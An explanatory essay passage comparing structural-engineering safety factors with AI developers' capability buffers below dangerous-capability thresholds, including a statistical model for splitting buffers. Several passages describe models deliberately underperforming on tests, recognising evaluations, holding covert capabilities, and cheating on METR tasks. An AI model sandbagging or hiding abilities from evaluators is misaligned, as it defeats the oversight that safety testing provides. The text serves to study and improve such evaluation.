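The factor of 1.08 covers only the scatter of the yield stress, whereas the 1.15 for new structures also covers misplaced bars and errors in the bending formula. Adding the Eurocode coefficients for those two sources, 0.05 and 0.025, raises the factor to 1.14 and lowers the resistance from 233 to about 221 kN·m, just below the required 223. The beams may well be adequate, because Lang's survey found dimensions within modern tolerances and bending formulas tend to underestimate strength. But their margin is smaller than the first calculation suggests, so testing a second bar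 from another beam would be worth some damage.

Reassessment can also uncover a mistake in the original design. *Assessment of an existing structure by advanced analysis and partial factor methods*, which uses a real building as its example, describes the consequences of such discoveries, including budget overruns, wasted materials and people left without their homes or workplaces.

### Lower targets for existing structures

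Lang kept the target of 3.8 for new buildings, but many countries accept a lower one for existing structures. The Dutch standard NEN 8700 has two lower levels. An owner who repairs a structure must bring it up to the first. A structure below the second is unfit for use, and the authorities must order its closure and alteration. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder give these values of β for structures in which wind does not dominate.

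| Consequence class | New | Repair | Unfit for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with some danger to life | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The targets for new structures usually apply to a reference period of 50 years for buildings and 100 years for bridges. The other targets in the table apply to a reference period of at least 15 years.

The target β values are lower for existing structures mainly because strengthening them costs more than adding strength to a new design, which shifts the economic optimum towards a higher failure probability. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder based the β reduction of 1.5 for the unfit level on what they call a crude study of this optimum, and checked it against commonly accepted targets. They chose the reduction of 0.5 for repair so that structures built to the old Dutch codes could pass without trouble, so the repair level largely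 reflects the safety level of those codes.

In the economic argument, a short remaining life does not change the best β for the whole of that life. The owner benefits from safety measures for fewer years, which makes them less worthwhile, but the structure also has fewer years in which it can fail, and the two effects cancel. A shorter life does reduce the greatest load the structure is likely to face. With the snow statistics used earlier, the greatest load in 15 years is on average lower than the greatest in 50 years by 24% of the 50-year mean.

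If the loads in the core example refer to the remaining life, the member had a β of 2.34 before testing and was unfit for use in class 2. The six cores averaging 34 MPa raise β to 3.53, which is above the repair level but below the target for a new building. If the cores average 26 MPa instead, the member remains unfit.

Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder derived partial factors from the reliability targets for Dutch motorway bridges of about 20 metres, using lorry weights that sensors recorded near the Moerdijk bridge in 2004. Where traffic governs, the factors on self-weight and traffic are 1.25 and 1.50 for a new bridge, 1.15 and 1.30 for repair, and 1.10 and 1.25 for the unfit level. If self-weight and traffic each produce a load effect of 100 kN, the required resistances are 275, 245 and 235 kN. A bridge with a resistance of 240 kN may therefore stay open, but an owner who repairs it must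 increase its resistance by at least 5 kN. The repair factors gave a β of 3.6 to 3.8 against a target of 3.8, which they accepted for the time being because the old code required 3.6 for new structures.

### The risk to people in old structures

Lower targets mean people in old structures face more risk than people in new ones, usually without knowing it. An ordinary building at the repair level has an average failure probability of about 1 in 31,000 a year, compared with 1 in 690,000 for a new one at its target. If 3% of failures kill a given occupant, as the Dutch rules assume for class 2, that occupant's yearly risk of death is about 1 in a million in the old building and 1 in 23 million in the new one.

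NEN 8700 addresses this by limiting individual risk to about 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit often determines the unfit level. In class 3, cost alone would have allowed a β of 2.8, but the limit raised it to 3.3. The limit also requires a reference period of at least 15 years, because applying a fixed β to a very short period would allow too high a risk each year. *Calibration of partial factors in the safety assessment*, a study of old concrete slab bridges, likewise finds that cost optimisation can lead to rather low reliability, so the target has to be based on human safety.

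The risk is indeed unequal, but making old buildings meet the new target would be an expensive way to reduce a risk of one in a million. The objection is stronger near the unfit level, where the same assumptions give a risk of about 1 in 80,000 a year. The result there depends heavily on the assumed 3%, which is a judgement.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rely more on records in *A practical framework for determining target reliability indices*, published in *Structural Safety*. Their framework starts with defining the decision and modelling the structure, then uses failure statistics and risk criteria to choose the target. They tried it on small and medium-span bridges in China, compiling records of 241 collapses between 1983 and 2024. From these they estimated how deadly collapses are, and then applied limits on individual and group risk, cost optimisation and the cost of saving an additional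 life.

They set three levels of target β for whole bridges and for single components. They choose among values using a version of the ALARP principle, under which owners reduce risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable. Like the surveys of failures described earlier, these records probably overrepresent fatal collapses, which leads to higher targets.

### The assessment standards in late 2026

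The international standard is still ISO 13822, *Bases for design of structures* (2010), which ISO confirmed in 2021. It covers both structures designed to accepted rules and those built from experience and good workmanship.

In Europe, CEN published the technical specification CEN/TS 17440 in July 2020 as a step towards a full standard, EN 1990-2. According to LNEC, the Portuguese civil engineering laboratory, EN 1990-2 was published on 18 March 2026 and the deadline for national adoption is 30 September 2027. CEN intended the standard to replace the specification, but LNEC still lists the specification as published.

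The 2024 draft makes partial factors the normal method and leaves reliability targets to each country. Engineers may adjust the factors on loads only where the national annex sets conditions for doing so. The draft also allows engineers to check a structure without calculation if a careful inspection finds no significant damage, they understand how the structure could fail, and it has performed well for long enough. The survival figures above suggest that good past performance is weak evidence unless the structure has experienced severe loads.

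CEN adds that a structure that does not meet current design standards is not necessarily unsafe. The formulas in those standards may also be unsuitable for it, because they assume modern materials, tolerances and reinforcement details.

Countries disagreed about when a new structure becomes an existing one. According to Lang, some proposed the notice of completion, others the approval for use or the end of the warranty period. CEN's rules do not let countries choose their own definitions. The date matters wherever existing structures have lower reliability targets, because a builder would benefit from having a defective new building assessed as an existing one.

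CEN's first draft amendment to EN 1990-2 is open for comment in Germany until 21 October 2026. According to BSI's *EN 1990-2:2026/prA1 Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design*, the amendment is meant to add rules for assessment with numerical methods and make changes that came up during the final vote. EN 1990-2 contains no rules for particular materials, and Lang expects most of the remaining work to be on these. Until the material committees finish those rules, engineers will often have to judge for themselves whether a modern formula suits an old beam.

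## Safety buffers for dangerous AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers also keep a margin below a limit, in their case a level of model capability. An AI model usually becomes more capable as its developer trains it with more computing power, or compute, and better methods. A capability threshold is a level at which the developer has decided in advance that its existing safeguards will no longer be enough. One example is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The capability buffer is the gap the developer keeps between a model's measured capability and the threshold.

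A developer that waited until a model's test results reached the threshold would probably act too late. Training may continue during testing, and stronger safeguards take time to build. Tests can also miss abilities that better prompts or tools would bring out, and their results are uncertain. Engineers who assess old bridges have similar measurement problems, but a bridge usually changes little between inspections.

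### The sixfold buffer of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels and placed its own model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place.

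The policy measured the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. If better methods get as much out of one unit of compute as three units used to give, the effective compute is three units. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and new tools.

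The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. Suppose a 90-day training run adds effective compute at a steady rate and would reach the dangerous level on its last day. With a sixfold buffer, the tests would start to trigger on day 15. If the testers checked just before that and found nothing, their next test would be due on day 60, which leaves 30 days to finish it. The factor of six is four for the gap between tests, multiplied by 1.5 for the time that testing takes.

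Anthropic dealt with hidden abilities mainly by defining level 3 to include any model that could reach it with extra training, prompting or tools costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost. But Anthropic also relied on the buffer to compensate for weak test results in the middle of training, when a model has not yet had all its fine-tuning. The factor of 1.5 therefore had to cover these weak results in addition to its original purpose, and Anthropic added no separate allowance for them.

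### A buffer without a number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

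The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required models to be "sufficiently far below" each threshold. It called for full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

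If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. One advantage over a fixed factor is that poor evidence leads to earlier action, whereas a factor of six stays the same however bad the tests are. However, an outsider cannot check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. The chief executive and one designated officer decided whether it was.

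Part of the buffer allowed for changes to a model in the months after testing, when a customer might fine-tune it or a thief might steal and improve it. Anthropic called the effects of such changes very difficult to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the designated officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

Anthropic set a checkpoint below its thresholds for automated AI research: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic could conclude that it had not reached the thresholds either. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that ruling out the lower of those thresholds had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

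Biological risk had been similarly hard to assess. Anthropic introduced level 3 safeguards for some models in May 2025 as a precaution. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which models pass most quick biology tests. Anthropic therefore cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too limited to show that it is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

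### Acting on a forecast

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no numerical buffer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy would have stopped development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, although it says it may pause in others. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with earlier updates for models that pose significantly greater risks.

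The wording of one threshold, Anthropic's for automated AI research, still provides something of a buffer. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it met if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate that would have occurred without AI's help, provided that AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Because an expectation is enough, the company can act before any model reaches the threshold.

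*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 10 November amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* dates the previous version of the prospectus, which warned that the threshold might be close, to 2 November.

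METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the forecast came almost four months late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

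This was METR's second disagreement of the year. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Neither review shows that the models were dangerous. But two groups with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about which side of the line the models were on, and they cannot settle that disagreement using a buffer defined only as "far enough".

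### Other developers and the European code

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 also used a factor of six, but for the interval between tests rather than the size of the buffer. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and to set its warning thresholds low enough that a model would not reach a critical level before the next test. By Anthropic's 2023 reasoning, the buffer would have to be larger than sixfold, and with the same allowance of 1.5 for testing time it would be ninefold.

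OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Reaching High gives some warning of Critical, but OpenAI set no numerical margin between a test result and either level.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks for an explicit safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and take account of uncertainty about

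- the source of the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment,
- the assessment itself, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, or a poor record of similar assessments, and
- the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off.

The code gives no number for the margin or for any of its parts. It also groups incomplete elicitation with inaccurate assessment, although a developer would reduce the first with better prompts and tools and the second partly with more test questions. A buffer below a capability threshold does not cover failure of the safeguards, which is separate from the model's capability.

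### How fast capabilities grow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are close to four months.

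For a developer that tests every six months, the horizon would grow between tests by a factor of 4.1 if it doubled every 89 days, 2.8 if it doubled every four months, and 1.8 if it doubled every seven months.

METR's investigation at Anthropic used another measure, an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3.

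At 1.9 times the old rate, six months bring as much progress as 11 months did before. To allow no more progress between tests than before, a developer would have to test about every three months, or every two months at the top of the confidence interval. The 2023 buffer would also last about half as long. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold increase in effective compute per year as an example of normal progress, and an 81-fold increase as an example of doubled progress. A sixfold buffer lasts ten months at the first rate and five at the second.

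METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a developer that counted only raw compute would have missed it. People outside Anthropic could easily have missed it too, because the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all more capable than anything it had released. As thezvi notes, the released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

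The measured rate is better supported than the explanation for it. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so readers cannot check much of it.

All these growth figures come from general tasks, mainly software work and broad benchmarks. They are fairly directly relevant to the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic defines by the overall rate of progress. They are much less informative about biological weapons, where a lack of laboratory skill or materials may hold people back even if a model's scores keep doubling.

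### What tests fail to bring out

The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a model shows in an evaluation and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in steps or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but repeated attempts can matter a lot. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, although an attacker also needs a way to recognise the right answer.

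In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) compared many techniques for improving a trained model by estimating how much training compute would have raised its score by the same amount. Matching most of the techniques would have taken more than five times as much compute, and matching some would have taken more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

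These gains are large compared with the sixfold buffer of 2023. If testers overlooked one technique worth a factor of five, only a factor of 1.2 would remain, less than the 1.5 needed for testing time alone. The comparison is rough, because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results on general benchmarks and ran no experiments of their own. Techniques also overlap, so their gains do not simply multiply.

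The first scores on a set of tests for hacking, a dangerous capability, were also a very poor guide to what language models could do on those tests. Researchers at Meta had published the tests, in which models looked for flaws in short programs. In 2024 Google's security team Project Zero reran them in *Project Naptime*, giving the models tools such as a debugger, room to reason and repeated attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. The higher scores do not mean that the models were dangerous hackers, because small test programs are much easier to attack than real systems.

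A model might also deliberately perform below its ability in a test, a problem structural engineers do not face when they test materials. Anthropic raised this possibility in 2023 for future models. The limitations listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that Anthropic's models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

### How uncertain the measurements are

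Even with good elicitation, a score is only an estimate. In December 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks in its test set.

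METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating on the tests. More tasks would not have narrowed this range. The two figures differ by a factor of 24, or about 18 months of progress at the same doubling time, and METR considered neither robust. The reliability index had a similar problem early on, when the same beam had several values of β depending on how an engineer wrote the equation.

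Both results concern general software tasks. For the biological threshold, Anthropic reports ambiguity but does not quantify it, so a developer has no figure for calculating an allowance.

The research threshold, which requires the rate of progress to double, does allow a rough calculation. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is a factor of 1.9, with an interval that extends well to either side of 2. Treating the interval as a degree of belief and assuming its upper half is roughly lognormal gives about a 40% chance that the rate has at least doubled. Anthropic would still have to judge how much of the increase AI had caused and whether it would continue.

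## Splitting an AI capability buffer into separate allowances

A capability buffer resembles the safety margin of a beam, with the threshold as the resistance and the model's capability as the load effect. A structural engineer would try to separately measure the three sources of error (growth between tests, incomplete elicitation and measurement noise) and give each its own allowance.

### Margins that others have proposed

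No known published proposal gives each error its own numerical allowance. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose list of uncertainties appears above, comes closest. It also asks developers to describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office and to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier, optionally as a probability distribution. But a developer can comply without dividing the margin among the errors.

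METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) repeats the code's list without numbers, but its forecast template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a model passes the next tier. A developer who filled them in could work out the expected growth and its scatter.

Other proposals use a single margin and choose its size by judgement, without a calculation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual practice as a buffer measured in effective compute or in months. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway there. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) borrows from structural engineering, citing factors of four or more for critical fasteners,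 and recommends more frequent inspection where a margin that large is impractical. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks for a large margin because later scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps) may add capability.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell what a single margin covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could only infer that one developer's "safety buffer" probably allowed for improvements after training, and scored the developer 25% for its explanation.

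### The combined allowance

Capability measures such as METR's time horizon grow by multiplication, so it is easiest to work with natural logarithms. A doubling then adds 0.69 wherever it starts. If M is the measured capability, the capability C just before the next test is

ln C = ln M + g + e + n

Here g is the growth between tests, e is the elicitation gap and n is the measurement error. The buffer B is the factor by which the threshold exceeds the measured capability at which the developer acts. For normally distributed, independent errors, it is

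ln B = μ_g + μ_e + k√(σ_g² + σ_e² + σ_n²)

Each μ is an expected value, and each σ is a standard deviation. The measurement error has an expected value of zero. The multiplier k serves the same purpose as the reliability index β. Limiting the chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed to 5% requires a k of 1.645.

The buffer includes the expected growth and the expected elicitation gap in full, because the developer expects both to occur. The three uncertainties are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, because all three errors are unlikely to be bad at once.

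### An illustrative case

Suppose a developer tests every six months and measures capability by time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, its natural logarithm is expected to grow by 1.5 × 0.693, or 1.04, between tests. The standard deviation of 0.3 around that growth and the elicitation gap of 0.5 ± 0.4 are assumptions. A gap of 0.5 means the model can handle tasks 1.65 times as long as the tests show.

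METR's 95% interval for OpenAI's GPT-5, from 117 to 480 minutes, supplies the noise. The logarithm of 480 ÷ 117 is 1.41, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.36. The buffer is then

ln B = 1.04 + 0.50 + 1.645 × √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.36²) = 2.55

which is a factor of about 13. For an invented threshold of 100 hours, the developer would have to act once tests showed a horizon of about 8 hours.

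A developer who instead took a separate 95% allowance for each error and multiplied the three would get a buffer of 27. If the errors are independent, that buffer reduces the chance of an unnoticed crossing to about 1 in 430, far below the intended 1 in 20.

| | Expected value | Standard deviation | Share of variance | Factor within the buffer of 13 | Separate 95% factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
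| Growth | 1.04 | 0.30 | 24% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Elicitation gap | 0.50 | 0.40 | 42% | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Measurement noise | 0 | 0.36 | 34% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Combined | 1.54 | 0.62 | 100% | 13 | 27 |

Growth is the least uncertain of the three but takes half of the buffer on the logarithmic scale. Elicitation takes 36% and noise 14%.

A factor of 13 is nearly 15 months of growth at the assumed rate, so the developer will usually act early. In the median case, a model that tested just below the alert level would be at only about 36% of the threshold six months later. Limiting the chance of an unnoticed crossing to 1 in 1,000 would require a buffer of 31, and meeting the Eurocode β of 3.8 would require 48.

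### More frequent tests and better elicitation

The factors in the table depend on one another, because reducing the scatter in one error increases the others' share of the variance. The Eurocodes avoid this with fixed sensitivity factors, which also work here. With fixed weights of 0.5 for growth, 0.65 for elicitation and 0.6 for noise, each factor is exp(μ + weight × 1.645 × σ), so reducing one error changes only that error's factor.

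| Change | Growth | Elicitation | Noise | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 2.53 | 1.43 | 13 |
| Test every three months | 1.90 | 2.53 | 1.43 | 6.9 |
| Halve the elicitation gap and its scatter | 3.62 | 1.59 | 1.43 | 8.2 |
| Halve the noise | 3.62 | 2.53 | 1.19 | 11 |

The second row assumes that halving the interval also halves the scatter in growth. The full formula gives buffers of 7.0, 8.4 and 11 for the three improvements, so the fixed weights are almost as accurate.

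Halving the noise helps least and, by the usual rule for sampling errors, would take about four times as many test tasks. Testing more often helps most, but the calculation leaves out the time needed to run the tests and prepare safeguards. If that takes two months, capability grows for eight months with half-yearly tests and for five with quarterly ones. Quarterly testing then still cuts the buffer nearly in half, from about 20 to about 11.

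### Putting a number on the elicitation gap

The elicitation figures have the weakest support. METR (2024) tried to measure the gains from elicitation so that developers could set a safety margin. It tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, such as fixing a faulty server or answering difficult science questions. The raw model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

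These results suggest that most of the gap closes once a developer has competently trained the model to act as an agent. METR called them inconclusive and expected substantial room for improvement. It had limited ability to fine-tune the model, and the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities. Converting a gain in percentage points into a longer time horizon also requires knowing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

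The survey of published techniques by Davidson and colleagues points to a larger gap. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's example of normal progress, and the time horizon doubles every four months, a technique worth five times the training compute corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 instead of 0.5. The buffer then rises from 13 to about 35. The conversion is rough, but it shows how much the buffer depends on whether testers have overlooked a single good technique.

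The shape of the distribution matters too. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 makes the gap negative 11% of the time, although noise aside, a test cannot draw out more than the model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a model in which tests can only underestimate. They rank tests by the level of danger y that each can detect, and describe how good the tests are at each level by a sensitivity r(y). If a model has reached level y_t, the chance that the tests miss its crossing of a threshold y* is

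exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y_t

With a constant sensitivity of 2 per logarithmic unit, tests underestimate capability by about 0.5 units on average. A model one unit past the threshold (2.7 times) still goes undetected 14% of the time.

This implies an exponential distribution for the gap, which has a longer tail than the normal distribution. In the illustrative case, it raises the buffer from 13 to 16 for a 5% chance of an unnoticed crossing, and from 31 to about 110 for a 1 in 1,000 chance. A developer can therefore make a tolerable estimate for a loose target but not for a strict one, because no available data could establish the shape of the tail. Bova and colleagues expect that the distribution will usually be difficult to quantify accurately.

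The allowances for growth and elicitation can also overlap. METR intended its margin to cover both the developer's own improvements before the next test and those of outsiders, such as someone who steals the model. But a trend in time horizons already includes developers' improvements over time. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a study for SaferAI, treats such gains as something to forecast, which would put them under growth. The elicitation allowance should cover only what a skilled person could already get out of the model on the day of the test, so that later gains are not counted twice.

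### Conditions for using the structural method

The formula gives a usable buffer if five conditions hold:

- the tests and the threshold lie on the same scale,
- past errors are a fair guide to the next one,
- the developer knows roughly how the errors are related,
- the tests still contain tasks that the model cannot do, and
- the model performs as well in tests as in use.

Structural engineers meet the equivalent conditions reasonably well for ordinary beams. They have measured strengths and loads, build many similar members, and have a long record of the level of safety that society has accepted. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety arguments are not enough on their own for AI, partly because people discover new capabilities after a model's release.

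The American calibration of 1980 took its target from existing structures, so much of the error in the statistics cancelled. AI has no accepted safety record to supply a target, so errors do not cancel in the same way, and an error in the assumed gap carries directly into the buffer. Because the 5% in the example also lacks such a record, a developer would have to derive a target from the consequences of a crossing, as structural committees do when they minimise expected cost.

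*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a step in that direction by basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological weapons, it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. The threshold's position is therefore uncertain too, like a beam's resistance. If that position has a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, the illustrative buffer rises from 13 to 22.

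A larger allowance can compensate for having only a few past cases, provided that they resemble the next one. Suppose a developer knows, for five earlier models, how far capability had exceeded the test result by the time of the next test. Because five cases leave both the average and the scatter uncertain, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.34, and the buffer from 13 to 20. Developers could collect such cases by retesting old models with the best current techniques.

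In the example, growth at 1.9 times the expected rate should happen about once in 1,000 intervals. But METR's best estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is also 1.9 times, though on a different measure. At that rate, a developer with a buffer of 13 would have a 45% chance of missing the crossing, and would need a buffer of 33 to bring that chance back to 5%.

Testing after a set amount of progress, instead of a set number of months, is a better remedy than a buffer that large, because faster growth then brings the next test forward. METR's example framework suggests light tests at every doubling of effective compute, and the developer with the unexplained "safety buffer" says it may test more often or adjust its alert level if progress exceeds the buffer. Testing by progress works when growth accelerates steadily, but it fails if one breakthrough takes a model past the threshold between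 two tests, and nobody knows how to predict the size of such a jump.

The errors may rise together. For example, a new way of training agents could both speed up growth and widen the gap between old tests and real ability. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the buffer rises to 19. If all three always rise together, it reaches 27, the same as multiplying separate allowances. A larger buffer can therefore cover correlated errors, and it doesn't need to exceed 27 as long as the standard deviations are right and the errors are jointly normal.

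Splitting the buffer does not cover errors that developers have in common. If every company uses the same tests and elicitation methods, they may all miss the same ability, much as structural members designed with the same faulty formula can fail together. Using evaluators with different methods would help more than increasing every company's safety factor.

**Tests that run out of difficult tasks.** METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was much wider above the estimate than below it. The upper half implies a standard deviation of 0.74, which would raise the buffer to 20. A larger allowance works until a model solves nearly every task, after which the score hardly changes as capability grows. In Bova and colleagues' model, sensitivity is zero above the hardest test, so the chance of missing a crossing there stays the same however capable the AI becomes.

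Harder tests are the only real answer. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that progress between the two levels does not go unnoticed for long. Even good tests have errors that their published intervals do not include. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists notes on the limits of the time-horizon measure, the effect of scaffolding, and a modelling error that METR corrected. A developer would need a separate allowance for such errors, as structural codes have for errors in the calculation model.

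No known method fully solves the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish only a lower limit on capability, because evaluators cannot tell whether they have found everything a model can do. A model that deliberately performs badly could be any distance above its score, so a distribution fitted to honest results cannot be used to estimate its capability. They accept that fine-tuning may bring out abilities for which people can supply training examples, but it would not help with abilities that no human has. Their case is mostly argument, but a larger factor would be no more reliable against this problem than a larger partial factor is against a load the designer forgot.

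The requirement for a common scale also causes trouble because developers often test for simpler precursor abilities and assume that these appear well before the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out this implicit assumption. More frequent tests or a larger buffer may still catch a dangerous ability that appears sooner than expected, but if it appears at the same time as its precursor, there is no warning period for a buffer to protect.

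Software tasks come closest to meeting the five conditions, since METR has measured many models on one scale of task length. Biology is much further from meeting them. No one knows how to convert a multiple-choice score into a person's chance of making a weapon, so a developer could not say what a factor of 13 meant.

### One buffer or several judged allowances

If most of the inputs are guesses, there is a case for keeping a single buffer. One deliberately cautious margin is easy to state and does not imply more knowledge than the developer has. It may also cover dangers that nobody has listed, which is Doorn and Hansson's reason for keeping safety factors in engineering. A single buffer also gives a developer under commercial pressure only one number to argue for lowering, instead of three.

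The first structural codes with separate factors also relied on judgement, but still shifted some of the margin to where the uncertainty was greater. Their committees could check the total margin against designs they trusted, so dividing it poorly did limited damage. AI developers have no trusted total to check against, so when they guess the allowances, they also guess the overall level of safety.

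In the example, if all three standard deviations were 50% larger than guessed, a buffer of 13 would leave a 14% chance of an unnoticed crossing instead of 5%. If the average elicitation gap were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the chance would be 49%. Errors in the expected values are more dangerous, and a single undivided buffer makes them hard to find. Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023, for example, had no separate allowance for weak results in the middle of training.

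For software and research abilities, splitting the buffer by judgement therefore seems better than using one number, as long as developers publish the assumptions and label them as judgements. An outside reviewer could then accept the growth figure, dispute the elicitation gap and recalculate the buffer. The developer would also know what it gained by testing more often. Someone other than the developer should set the minimum values, as in structural design, where designers do not choose their own partial factors.

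For biological weapons, splitting the buffer into three guessed factors would be little better than using one. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger, a decision that did not require a capability scale. Until somebody can relate test scores to real-world ability, that rule is more honest than a calculated buffer.
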